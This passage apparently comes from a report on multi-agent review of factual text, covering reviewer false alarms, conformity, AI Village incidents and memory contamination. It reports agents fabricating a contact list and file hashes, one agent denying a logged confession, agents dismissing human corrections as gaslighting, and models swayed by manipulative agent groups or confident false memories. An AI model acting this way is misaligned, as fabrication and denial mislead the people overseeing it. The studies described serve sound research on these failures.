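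Finally, a reviewer may lack the context needed to see that a claim is correct. A reviewer that can't see the log of the timing test may call the result unsupported even though the log fully supports it. *CAAFC* reports that three models all rejected 49 claims that fact-checkers had labelled true, and attributes this to a mismatch between the claims and the evidence.

The reviewer's severity labels don't separate sound objections from false ones very well. Song's outside reviewers called 70.0% of their correct findings Major or Critical, but they gave the same labels to 54.7% of their false alarms. If an author agent read only the Major and Critical objections, about 33% of them would match a planted error, compared with 28% of all objections.

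### What obedience costs

In the first section's example, an author agent that accepted every objection more than doubled the number of errors. For 100 claims, 5 of them false, the reviewer raises an average of 2.5 sound objections and 9.5 false ones, so accepting them all leaves 5 − 2.5 + 9.5 = 12 errors. An author agent that accepts 90% of the sound objections and 20% of the false ones judges them rather well, but its text still has 5 − 2.25 + 1.9 = 4.65 errors. The review then removes only 0.35 errors on average, compared with 2.5 if the agent judged every objection correctly.

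In general, let *p* be the share of claims that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Let *a* be the share of sound objections that lead to a correct repair, and *b* the share of false objections that spoil a true claim. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *r* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*,

or, rearranged, if *a*/*b* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr*). In the example, the author agent has to be 3.8 times as likely to act on a sound objection as on a false one. If only 1% of the claims were false to begin with, the required ratio would be 19.8. A reviewer that helps a careless author agent can therefore harm a careful one.

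In the programming experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the pass rates imply that GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs and repaired only three when it reviewed Claude's work. When it reviewed its own weaker programs, it broke six and repaired 21.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found the same effect when 29 open models reconsidered their own answers without new evidence. Two of the models repaired the same share of their errors, which makes their results easy to compare.

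| Model and task | Correct at first | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions on a passage | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had so many correct answers that it lost 159 and gained only 122. Across the yes/no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. Zhang also gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to reconsider. The more forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones. A prompt that tells an author agent to "address every comment" may well have the same effect, though Zhang didn't test review comments.

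The figure of 12 errors assumes that the author agent replaces each disputed claim with the reviewer's version, but the agent could delete the claim instead. Deleting all 12 would leave 88 claims, of which 2.5 (2.8%) would be false. The text would lose 9.5 true claims but gain no false ones, so deletion suits claims that the text can do without, unlike the one about the growth rate of attention.

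### The argument of "One Axis, No Brake"

Since accepting every revision does harm, the obvious safeguard is a filter that accepts good revisions and blocks bad ones. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that such a filter is hard to build. Changing a right answer does harm, while changing a wrong one either repairs it or does no further damage. To identify harmful revisions, the filter therefore has to determine whether the original answer was right. Its accuracy is limited by the signals available to it and, if those signals all come from the model, by the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

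Hu calls this ability self-knowledge and measures it by AUROC, the probability that a score, such as the model's stated confidence, is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect self-knowledge gives 1.

In the main experiment, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each then learned how many other agents had supposedly chosen a different answer, without any reasons, and answered again. One model said correctly that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. When three peers picked the reverse, it switched. (The next section, "When agents agree on a false claim", deals with pressure from several agents.)

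Across six model families, the AUROC for self-knowledge ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. Hu then tried to build the filter in several ways:

- A filter based on the model's confidence caught about 95% of the harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too.
- A classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.81 to 0.83, which was no better than the best measures of self-knowledge.
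- A simple text classifier that read the model's written reasons for switching scored 0.46, about the same as guessing.
- Altering the activations along a direction associated with correctness changed how often a model revised its answers. Within the moderate range, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

Larger models had the same limit. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 on the science questions and 0.67 on the misconceptions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that its models couldn't reliably identify their correct answers, and that repeated self-correction mostly introduced more errors than it fixed.

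Even an imperfect filter can help, so "no brake" is an overstatement. The table applies Hu's range to the example with 2.5 sound and 9.5 false objections. It assumes that the author agent's doubt about a claim follows a bell curve with the same spread for true and false claims, and that the agent accepts an objection only when its doubt about the claim exceeds the most favourable threshold.

| AUROC | Sound objections accepted | False objections accepted | Errors left, from 5 |
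|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1% | 0.2% | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 30% | 4% | 4.7 |
| 0.89 | 54% | 5% | 4.1 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 2.5 |

The best policy at the bottom of Hu's range is to ignore nearly every objection, while at the top the filter achieves about a third of the possible improvement. On these assumptions, the author agent in the earlier calculation would need an AUROC of about 0.93 to accept 90% of the sound objections and only 20% of the false ones, which is higher than any of Hu's models achieved.

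Some of Zhang's filters worked. On the yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with a filter that decided when to revise using only signals in the first answer. Another model improved from 56.1% to 83.7% by revising everything, and its filter prevented that entire gain. Zhang calls the filter results exploratory because the records don't show that the test data were separate from the tuning data. If Qwen's gain with the filter is real, it is compatible with Hu's argument that there is a limit to how well a filter can work, which doesn't rule out a net benefit.

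The argument also fits multiple-choice answers better than prose, because any change from a correct option gives a wrong answer, while an author agent can revise a true sentence and keep it true. For example, the agent could respond to the objection about linear attention by adding that some implementations save memory, which answers the reviewer's point and leaves the claim about computation unchanged.

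### Whether outside evidence escapes the argument

Even with evidence, the filter still has to determine whether the author agent's original claim was right. But Hu's low scores are for signals the model already had, and a source or a test can supply a new one. When the agent counts the comparisons itself, it learns that "quadratically" was right, even if it had no confidence in the word before.

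Hu accepts this, and recommends adding an outside verifier or retrieved evidence before the revision instead of filtering afterwards. The experiments didn't test this recommendation, because they didn't cover agents with search or other tools. They also gave the models no reasons for the disagreement, whereas a good review contains an argument that the author agent can check. An objection that includes a calculation may therefore be easier to judge than the ones in Hu's experiments, although one with a persuasive false argument could be harder.

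In the mathematics tests by Madaan and colleagues, self-correction helped substantially only when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Jin and Chen propose a filter for code review that runs tests on both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version. If the original passes, the reviewer's objection is much weaker, and if the corrected version fails, the author agent has a good reason to reject the correction.

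Such a filter depends on the tests, which may not cover the case the reviewer had in mind. Similarly, an author agent that misreads a paper becomes more confident in its error. Outside evidence therefore helps only to the extent that it is correct and the agent can interpret it.

Hu also suggests that the agent write down in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a preliminary test, this exposed some harmful revisions, because the model's stated reasons for them didn't match what it had written. An author agent could do the same before it opens the review, for instance by noting that only a count of operations would make it change the growth rate.

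### Checking the objections themselves

If author agents can't judge objections reliably, another system could check the objections first. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) test this on reviews of scientific papers. (This is Dingjie Song, not the Song cited for the studies with planted errors.) Their dataset, ReviewFact, contains 9,267 review comments on 217 papers in language processing, machine learning and the natural sciences. People wrote most of the comments, and AI systems wrote the rest.

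The task is to score how likely a comment is to contain a factual error, meaning a claim about the paper that the paper doesn't support. For example, one reviewer complained that a method was hard to reproduce because its authors had tested it only on a model that wasn't publicly available, but an appendix reported results on a public model. The task doesn't cover whether a criticism is important or reasonable.

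The labels come from experts who had judged the comments for three earlier datasets. For the natural sciences, GPT-5.5 read the experts' reasons for judging comments incorrect and decided which of those comments contained factual errors. Two of the paper's authors repeated this for 178 comments and agreed with GPT-5.5 about as well as they agreed with each other. Of the 6,466 comments on language-processing papers, 308 (4.8%) contained a factual error. In 149 of these, the reviewer had misunderstood the paper, and in 145, the reviewer had said something was missing when it was there.

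PremiseCheck first has a language model rewrite the comment as up to six explicit statements, without reading the paper. For example, "Did the authors try other models?" becomes the statement that the paper doesn't report other models. A decision model, which costs little to run and returns only the probability that a statement is true, then determines whether each statement concerns the paper or general knowledge and checks it accordingly. The comment receives the score of its least probable statement, because one false premise is enough to make the comment wrong.

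The table compares this with having GPT-5.5 read the whole paper for every comment. Accuracy is AUROC, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural sciences | Cost per comment (language processing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 2.2 cents |
| PremiseCheck | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 1.1 cents |
| PremiseCheck, rewriting without extended reasoning | 63.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 0.5 cents |

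The saving is real, but neither system is accurate. Given a false comment and a correct one, either would pick the false one only about two times in three. The score rises to 71.5 on the language-processing reviews when both systems see all the comments in a review together and their rankings are averaged. The decision model scored 83.8 on single statements that people had written about a paper. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what a comment asserts, which a reviewer agent could make easier by stating each objection in one explicit sentence.

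Among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample. The base rate was 4.8%, so 10% to 14% of the flagged comments were false. Discarding them automatically would remove six to nine correct comments for every false one, so Song and colleagues intend the flags for a person, who sees the statement that the paper appears to contradict. If that person reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper, as ranked by the version that checks a whole review at once, they will see an error in 40% of the papers that have one.

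Such a checker would find more errors if an agent reviewer raised many false alarms, but ReviewFact covers only part of the problem. PremiseCheck could catch the false objection that the explainer never names the model used in its timing test, because the explainer does name it. The objection that attention is linear describes the explainer accurately but makes a false claim about attention. To reject it, the checker would have to rely on its general knowledge, which may contain the same misconception.

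### Where the checking can end

PremiseCheck also makes mistakes, and three annotators examined a sample of them. In 29 of 50 false alarms on the language-processing reviews, the language model introduced the fault when it rewrote the comment, for example by adding a claim that the reviewer hadn't made. The annotators also examined 50 errors that the system had apparently missed, and found the expert's label questionable in 20.

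Adding checkers helps up to a point. Suppose each checker forwards 90% of sound objections and 20% of false ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the author agent is the only judge, 4.65 errors remain, as before. Putting one checker before it reduces this to 3.36, and adding a second reduces it to 3.25. A third raises it to 3.37 because it blocks more sound objections than false ones. Real checkers share mistakes, so they would help less. No number of checkers can bring the total below 2.5, since checking objections can't reveal errors the reviewer missed.

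Checking a claim against a source or a test can end the chain of reviewers checking other reviewers early. A program can compare a quotation with its source, or test a calculation or a piece of code. These checks can also be wrong if the source is faulty or the test is badly chosen, but another agent can inspect the source or repeat the test without trusting whoever ran it first. If a model still has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, that judgment also needs review.

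When no source or test settles a dispute, a person can decide it. Experts make mistakes too, as the questionable labels in ReviewFact illustrate, but the person's decision is final because the publisher has made them responsible for the text. Their time is scarce, and the reviewer in the running example raises 12 objections per 100 claims. Automatic checks should therefore resolve as many objections as they can, and the person should start with the claims that would do the most damage if wrong.

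## When agents agree on a false claim

Five reviewer agents read the attention explainer, and all five approve a sentence that says the computation grows linearly. A publisher who sees this probably won't check further. But how strongly the approvals support the sentence depends on how the agents came to agree, and the publisher can't tell that from the verdicts alone.

If each agent checked the sentence separately, by counting comparisons or opening a source, all five are unlikely to be wrong together. But if they share a blind spot, they can all still miss the error, which is the problem of correlated errors from "What makes a reviewer independent of the author". The agents may also repeat one another. Conformity means changing an answer because other agents hold a different one, not because of new evidence. A reviewer that drops its objection after reading four approvals has conformed,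 but one that drops it after reading a calculation hasn't, even if the calculation is wrong.

### What five approvals are worth

The reviewer in the first section finds half of the false claims and flags 10% of the true ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.8. Suppose five such reviewers look at a claim in turn, and each of the last four repeats the first verdict with probability *c* and otherwise does its own check. If their checks are independent, five approvals multiply the odds by

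1.8 × [(*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*))]⁴.

Before review, 5% of the claims are false.

| How the last four reviewers work | Multiplier | False claims among those all five approve |
|---|---|---|
| Each does its own check | 18.9 | 0.3% |
| Each repeats the first verdict half the time | 4.6 | 1.1% |
| Each always repeats the first verdict | 1.8 | 2.8% |

If five agents review a claim and the last four only read the first agent's verdict instead of checking the claim, their approvals add no evidence that it is true.

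This can show up in the log of past verdicts. Five reviewers of this quality who worked independently would all give the same verdict on only about 56% of claims, because each makes a fair number of mistakes and they would err on different claims. If they were unanimous on 95%, they are either copying each other or sharing blind spots. Rerunning some of the reviews in separate sessions distinguishes the two, because agreement from copying will mostly disappear while agreement from shared blind spots will remain.

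### The Mandela-effect study

In 2009 the writer Fiona Broome described how she and many other people falsely remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. (He died in 2013.) Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested whether a group of agents can produce a similar false memory in a language model. They used 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 tasks, from general knowledge to spotting errors in translations. For each question, a model picked the most tempting wrong answer.

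The model under test first answered alone. It then joined a conversation in which all the other agents argued for the wrong answer. In groups without roles, these agents took turns adding false evidence. In groups with roles, one agent proposed the wrong answer and another invented supporting details. A third claimed that everyone agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before letting the others persuade it.

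Xu and colleagues then counted the questions that the model had answered correctly alone but now got wrong. In some trials the model answered right after the conversation, and in others it answered in a new session with only a summary of the group's conclusions as background, much as a working agent relies on its notes. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Right answers lost to a plain group | Lost to a group with roles | Lost to a plain group, from the summary |
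|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 35.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 68.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Every model gave up many correct answers, and nine of the 13 gave up more to the group with roles than to the plain group. Knowing a subject well gave little protection. When answering alone, models were wrong on only 9.4% of general knowledge questions, but a plain group led them to abandon 48.1% of their correct answers. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant either, since the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more vulnerable overall than the smallest.

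Models usually kept the false belief after the conversation ended. When given only a summary of a plain group's discussion, 12 of the 13 models lost fewer correct answers than they had immediately after the discussion, but for ten of them the loss was still at least 70% as large. GPT-5 was an exception and made fewer errors with the summary than it had alone. The paper's results for summaries of groups with roles contradict one another. It reports that GPT-5 lost only 1.67% of its correct answers, which would make its error rate at most about 19%, but it also reports an error rate of 39.33%.

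Larger groups were not always more persuasive. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single agent overturned about 37% of correct answers and a plain group of seven overturned about 56%, so most of the effect came from hearing one false argument. Groups with roles were most persuasive at six agents. With nine or more, the models did better than they had alone, which Xu and colleagues attribute to suspicion of a well-coordinated group. The order of speakers could also explain this. In groups of up to eight, the doubter who changes its mind speaks last, but in groups of nine or more, agents who merely agree speak after it. Because the experiment changed group size and speaking order together, we can't tell which mattered.

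The proposed defences helped a good deal. One prompt told the model to settle on its own answer first, be sceptical of the group's claims and justify any change. It reduced GPT-4o's losses from 46.0% to 17.8% in plain groups and from 56.0% to 17.0% in groups with roles. A prompt to analyse the conversation for signs of manipulation reduced them less, to 26.5% and 25.2%.

The researchers also fine-tuned models by training them further on examples. After training only on examples of resisting false claims, Llama's losses to groups with roles fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But the model also rejected other agents' answers indiscriminately. When the whole group argued for the right answer, Llama abandoned 38.5% of the correct answers it had given alone. Adding examples of accepting good advice cut that to 1.1%, while losses to groups arguing for false claims rose slightly, to 21.5%. In their conference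 slides, Xu and colleagues say this mixed training reduced the effect by an average of 74.4%.

These rates measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when every other agent argues for a false one. They don't show how often groups of working agents end up in that situation, and the newest models tested date from 2025. Not every abandoned answer is a case of conformity, because the group also gave false arguments for its claim. Hu's experiment in the previous section isolates conformity better, since its models learned only how many agents disagreed with them.

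### Cases from the AI Village

In May 2025, the agents in the AI Village set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 claimed that they had a contact list of 93 people. No such list existed, and nobody had scripted the false claim, but the other agents went along with it. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says it took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), which Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised from the records, the agents searched their shared drive for hours, although several viewers told them the list had never existed. At one point o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for missing files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it looks like proof that somebody has the file.

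The agents could have settled the matter by asking for a link that a second agent could open. An agent with the file could have sent one in a minute, and the second agent could then have recomputed the hash. Searching was a poor test because, even if a search failed, the list could have been in another folder. The agents also came to believe that they had lost responses to their sign-up form, and an operator had to tell them that this was another hallucination. Three days later, Claude Opus 4 opened the actual form and found eight real sign-ups that nobody had noticed.

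The sabotage game of March 2026 put more strain on the agents' trust in one another. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules. The agents built a role-playing game together, and each secretly rolled a die every morning. Anyone who rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game. The others could call meetings and vote suspects out.

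Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it had rolled a one. When Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied having said it. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the logged message with its timestamp, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the log. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for spreading unverified information.

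Each doubter could have settled this by looking up the message in the chat history at the logged time. The denial should have counted for almost nothing, because a saboteur, who had every reason under the rules to deny the confession, was about as likely to deny it as an innocent agent.

In the same game, the agents unanimously voted out GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. DeepSeek-V3.2 suspected GPT-5, which had been rather quiet because of technical problems, and examined the irregular indentation in one of GPT-5's scripts. It assigned the letters E and G to the spacing, obtained the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and presented this as a hidden signature. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that every other agent went along with the claim.

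Applying the same method to someone else's script would have exposed the mistake. If each of 14 letters is equally likely to be an E or a G, the string contains "EGG" about 90% of the time, so the evidence would have looked just as damning for almost any agent in the Village.

The game also shows how reviewers can share a blind spot. To catch saboteurs, the agents scanned new code for words related to eggs and required two reviewers for every change. AI Digest reports that only two egg references got through in more than 300 changes. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 gave part of the screen an egg-shaped outline using only numbers in the styling code, and the change passed several scans and reviews. The agents repeatedly announced a perfect defence while the egg was in the game. Reviewers could miss it without copying one another because all the checks were based on text. Looking at the finished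 screen would have given them at least a chance of noticing it.

Kozobarich also describes a document that the agents hallucinated and spent a day looking for. When people told them it didn't exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. She doesn't date the incident, so it may overlap with the hunt for the contact list. The agents could cite logs, but these recorded only their searches for the document and their discussions of it. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village, describing the episode as the moment when the group chose its own experience over official statements.

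The agents could have checked that the document existed by looking for a record of who created it, when, and in which folder. If none of them could produce that record or quote a sentence from the document, their only evidence for it was their own conversation.

Sometimes the agents did run the right test. In 2025, they spent weeks documenting supposed bugs in their platform, and Tekofsky notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers. The agents tried to reproduce the reported bugs and failed for 48% of them, according to a model-written summary by AI Digest. An intermittent bug can escape such a test, but many of the reports were probably the agents' own mistakes in using the computer.

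### Circular verification

A group can agree on a true claim and still have no good reason to believe it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. The story was false, and both agents rejected it. To check, they messaged the owner's usual account to ask whether it still belonged to him. They received a reply confirming that it did, and both treated this as definitive.

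But an impostor in control of the account would have sent the same reply. The reply was about equally likely whether the email was true or false, so it barely changed the odds that the email was true. The agents then compared notes, and one described their agreement as good redundancy. Since both had relied on the same reply, the second agent's verdict barely changed the odds either.

This is circular verification, in which the evidence for a claim depends on the thing in doubt. The agents needed a way to reach the owner without using the disputed account, such as through a colleague who could speak to him in person. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents often have no access to anyone outside the platforms they work on, in which case the honest verdict is "cannot tell".

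Reviewers of a factual text can make the same mistake. Suppose the explainer cites a blog post for the claim that attention is linear, and two reviewers open the post and confirm that it says so. Their agreement shows that the explainer reports the post accurately, but it adds no evidence that the post is right.

### What discussion can add

Discussion among agents can still improve factual accuracy, at least when no agent is trying to mislead the others. In the experiments by Du, Wan and their colleagues described earlier, debate beat majority voting at arithmetic, and two different models working together judged summaries slightly better than either did alone.

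Discussion lets agents share the reasons behind their opinions, while a vote only counts the opinions. Suppose that four reviewers approve the explainer's claim about a linear variant, but a fifth has opened the cited paper and seen that the tests used only short texts. The fifth reviewer would lose a vote four to one, but in a discussion it can quote the passage and the others can look it up. Arithmetic probably suits debate for a similar reason, because agents can check each other's working line by line, whereas two agents that merely remember different dates have no evidence to show each other.

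Shapira and colleagues also saw agents pool what they knew. A researcher had separately asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When the agents later exchanged summaries of their work, the one that had refused warned the other that the requests followed the same pattern and looked like an attempt to probe their systems. They then agreed on a more cautious policy. Neither agent could have noticed the repetition alone. Their agreement rested on two separate observations, though it doesn't prove that the suspicion was justified.

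Agents in a discussion pass on false arguments as readily as true ones. In the Mandela-effect study, one agent with a plausible falsehood led some models to abandon more than a third of their correct answers. A designer therefore has to let agents share evidence without letting them treat the number of agents who believe a claim as a substitute for it.

### Preventing false agreement

The simplest precaution is to have each reviewer give its verdict before any discussion. Each reviewer works in its own session and submits a verdict with its evidence, and the program releases the verdicts only when it has them all. Xu and colleagues' prompt to settle on an answer first does something similar, but that model has read the group's arguments by then, while a reviewer in a separate session has not seen them. The sabotage game used the opposite order, with up to five minutes of discussion before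 a vote.

Once discussion starts, a reviewer that changes its verdict must name the evidence that changed it. The share of changes for which the reviewer can name no new evidence gives the designer a rough measure of conformity. The true rate of conformity is probably higher, because an agent may cite evidence that had nothing to do with its change of mind. The arrangement saves no money, because five reviewers have to do five full checks. A publisher that can't afford this would do better to pay for one careful review than for one review that four other agents endorse.

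Recording dissent matters because a majority can easily outvote the only reviewer that found the error. The table applies two rules to the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, with five independent reviewers.

| A claim goes to further checks if | False claims caught, of 50 | True claims held up, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 48 | 389 |
| At least three reviewers object | 25 | 8 |

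Majority rule discards nearly half of the errors that at least one reviewer found, though it also removes almost all the false alarms. Letting any single objection block publication would hold up two fifths of the true claims. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so five of them would catch fewer than 48 errors. A reasonable compromise is to record every objection with its reason, and to have a program or another agent test those that cite something testable, such as a passage or a calculation. An objection stays open until somebody answers it with evidence, however many agents disagree with it. In the sabotage game, this rule would have kept the logged confession under consideration after Sonnet's denial, and Opus 4.5 would have had no reason to apologise.

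A publication gate should count evidence by its source, not by the number of agents who cite it. Suppose that five reviewers approve the corrected claim that attention grows quadratically. One counted the comparisons for four tokens and for eight, and two others read that reviewer's verdict. The fourth opened a textbook, and the fifth opened a web page that quotes the same textbook. The gate should record two sources, the count and the textbook. This requires every reviewer to state what their verdict is based on, and someone to trace the web page back to the textbook. Sources also differ in quality, and here the first reviewer's count alone would be enough, since anyone can repeat it.

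By this standard, o3's contact list had only one source, o3's own statement, no matter how many agents repeated it. Corrections from people should meet the same standard, although Kozobarich argues that agents should treat human input as authority and not as one more signal to dispute. The Village's agents had been hearing from viewers as well as operators, and some viewers had misled them for fun, so a bare statement that something doesn't exist may not convince them. If an operator also posts the folder's contents, the agents can check the correction for themselves.

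## How shared memory spreads false claims

Suppose an operator posts the folder's contents, and the agents in the Village accept that o3's contact list never existed. The correction holds for the rest of that conversation, but an agent starts its next session from its stored notes. If those notes still mention a list of 93 people, the agent can start searching for it again. So the fourth premise, that a correction lasts, can fail even after a perfect review.

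### Notes, shared files and searchable stores

The simplest form of memory is a file of notes that an agent carries from one session to the next. In the AI Village, the program includes these notes in every prompt, so an error in them can affect anything the agent does. Each agent writes only its own notes, but claims still spread between agents because each records what the others post in the chat.

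Agents can also share files, such as a page of facts about attention that every author agent consults. An edit to that page reaches all of them, whether it is a correction or a mistake.

A searchable store holds many short entries, and a program retrieves only the ones that look relevant to the current task. It typically converts the query and the entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the entries closest to the query. Closeness depends mostly on topic, so the program retrieves a false entry about attention as readily as a true one.

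Memory systems differ in whether they keep provenance, the record of where a stored claim came from. Provenance is especially important in shared memory, because the agent that reads an entry often isn't the one that wrote it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that MemGPT keeps the raw log of a conversation, while Mem0 extracts facts and loses their provenance when it overwrites or deletes them as new ones arrive. Mastra rewrites its log of observations and keeps no provenance afterwards. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, whose own entries keep their citations and serve a whole organisation.

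### From "probably" to "verified"

Suppose an agent researching the attention explainer reads a forum post and writes this note: "Forum post: attention is probably linear in recent implementations. Unchecked." The claim is false, but the note accurately records what the agent read.

A week later, the notes have grown too long, and the program prompts the agent to condense them. The agent shortens this one to "Attention is linear in recent implementations," cutting the four words that gave the source and expressed doubt.

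Another agent then starts a second explainer and searches the store for how the computation needed for attention grows. It retrieves the shortened line, assumes somebody established the fact earlier, and writes "growth rate verified against team notes" in its work log. A reviewer agent with access to the same store finds the line too and approves the claim. Once the program saves the finished explainer, the store contains two entries that seem to support each other, but both come from one forum post that nobody checked.

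*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, identifies the same weak point. Many memory systems consolidate their entries by merging and compressing them, which can turn a hedged finding into an unhedged one. If nothing checks this step, the record of where the simplification came from is also lost.

Something similar may explain some of o3's inventions in the Village. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky reports that o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. She suspects that compressing o3's memory eventually removes the detail that such placeholders are made up. She found that o3 invented placeholder data and forgot it was fake far more than the other agents did. That fits her explanation but doesn't establish that compression was the cause.

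A stored verdict can also mislead when its wording is intact. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes memories in which every record is accurate, yet an agent relying on them publishes a claim that would now fail a check because the reasons for an earlier verdict no longer hold. For example, a reviewer agent marks the explainer's timing claim as Supported on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody replaces the log with one from a new test. Monday's record is still accurate, but an agent that relies on it on Wednesday may publish a claim that the current log contradicts.

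### What agents do with a confident note

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether memory products remove doubt from the claims they store, and whether agents then act on those claims. The agents had to grant or refuse requests for access to a computer system, which made it easy to see whether they relied on a stored claim.

Early in each conversation, somebody mentioned that a user called Alice was an administrator, and many unrelated messages followed. The remark had once been true, but Alice had since lost the role and was only allowed to view files. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned the conversations into stored facts. When a conversation included the change of role, both products updated their entry, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted none of the 16 requests. When the change had happened elsewhere, both stored an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted.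 The agent granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 with LangMem, although nobody had attacked the system.

Kwon also gave the products a casual, second-hand remark about a promotion, in five wordings. Both products rewrote it every time as a confident statement with a date, while a store that kept the conversation word for word never did. Changing the language model that extracted the facts made little difference. Each of the four models Kwon tried removed the doubt from at least four of the five wordings.

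To find out what the agents were responding to, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models.

| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% by all five models |
| The same, credited to a "system of record" | 81% by all five models |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 81% by four models, 68% by one |
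| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% by two models, 24% to 40% by three |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% to 1% |

The mix of requests capped the figure at 81%, so crediting the claim to an official system couldn't raise it. Crediting the claim to an ordinary user lowered the figure substantially for only one model. The models responded mainly to how confidently the claim was worded. A confident false claim that Alice was only a viewer made the three models tested refuse requests she was entitled to make, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes.

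The result for "reportedly" is a problem for careful note-writers, since the word is a standard way to mark a claim as second-hand. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B ignored it in their stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases and granted access anyway. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, did much better, wrongly granting only 5% of requests that rested on hearsay.

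Storing a remark word for word doesn't solve the problem if the model reading it overlooks the tentative wording. With the word-for-word store, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the remark about Alice was tentative, but the other four models granted as many requests as before. Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, constructed all the scenarios, so the rates apply only to them. The experiment is good evidence that memory products can make tentative claims seem certain, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with agents that write factual text.

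### Errors of writing, retrieval and composition

Memory contamination is the build-up of false claims in an agent's stored memory. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower version, in which a system confuses stable facts, single events and rules of behaviour because it stores them together. The paper groups the resulting errors by the stage at which they arise.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. The history contains a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a remark that a friend took it and felt better, and a rule to recommend common painkillers. The table extends this example to all three stages and adds invented errors from notes on attention.

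| Stage | Ibuprofen | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The system stores "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches" and omits the warning | The system stores a forum user's guess as a fact |
| Retrieval | The store contains the warning, but the search ranks the friend's recovery above it | The store contains the correct growth rate, but the search returns an entry on a linear variant |
| Composition | The model receives the warning but gives the friend's recovery more weight | The model receives both entries and applies the variant's growth rate to standard attention |

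Ha and colleagues sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems gave in a test on long conversations, and traced where each error began. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the model should have declined to give one, 97.7% of the errors began when the system wrote to memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% began in retrieval. Improving only retrieval will therefore leave most of the unsupported answers in place.

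These percentages probably understate composition errors, because the labeller, GPT-5.2, assigned each error to the earliest stage that had failed. If the system stored a bad entry and the model then misread it, the error counted only as a writing error.

A separate test, the most relevant to corrections, measured whether memory systems update a stored entry when the facts change. Mem0 made 25.5% of the required updates correctly and missed 74.0%. MemOS, the best of the earlier systems, made 62.1% correctly. Such a system could therefore receive a reviewer's correction and still keep the old claim.

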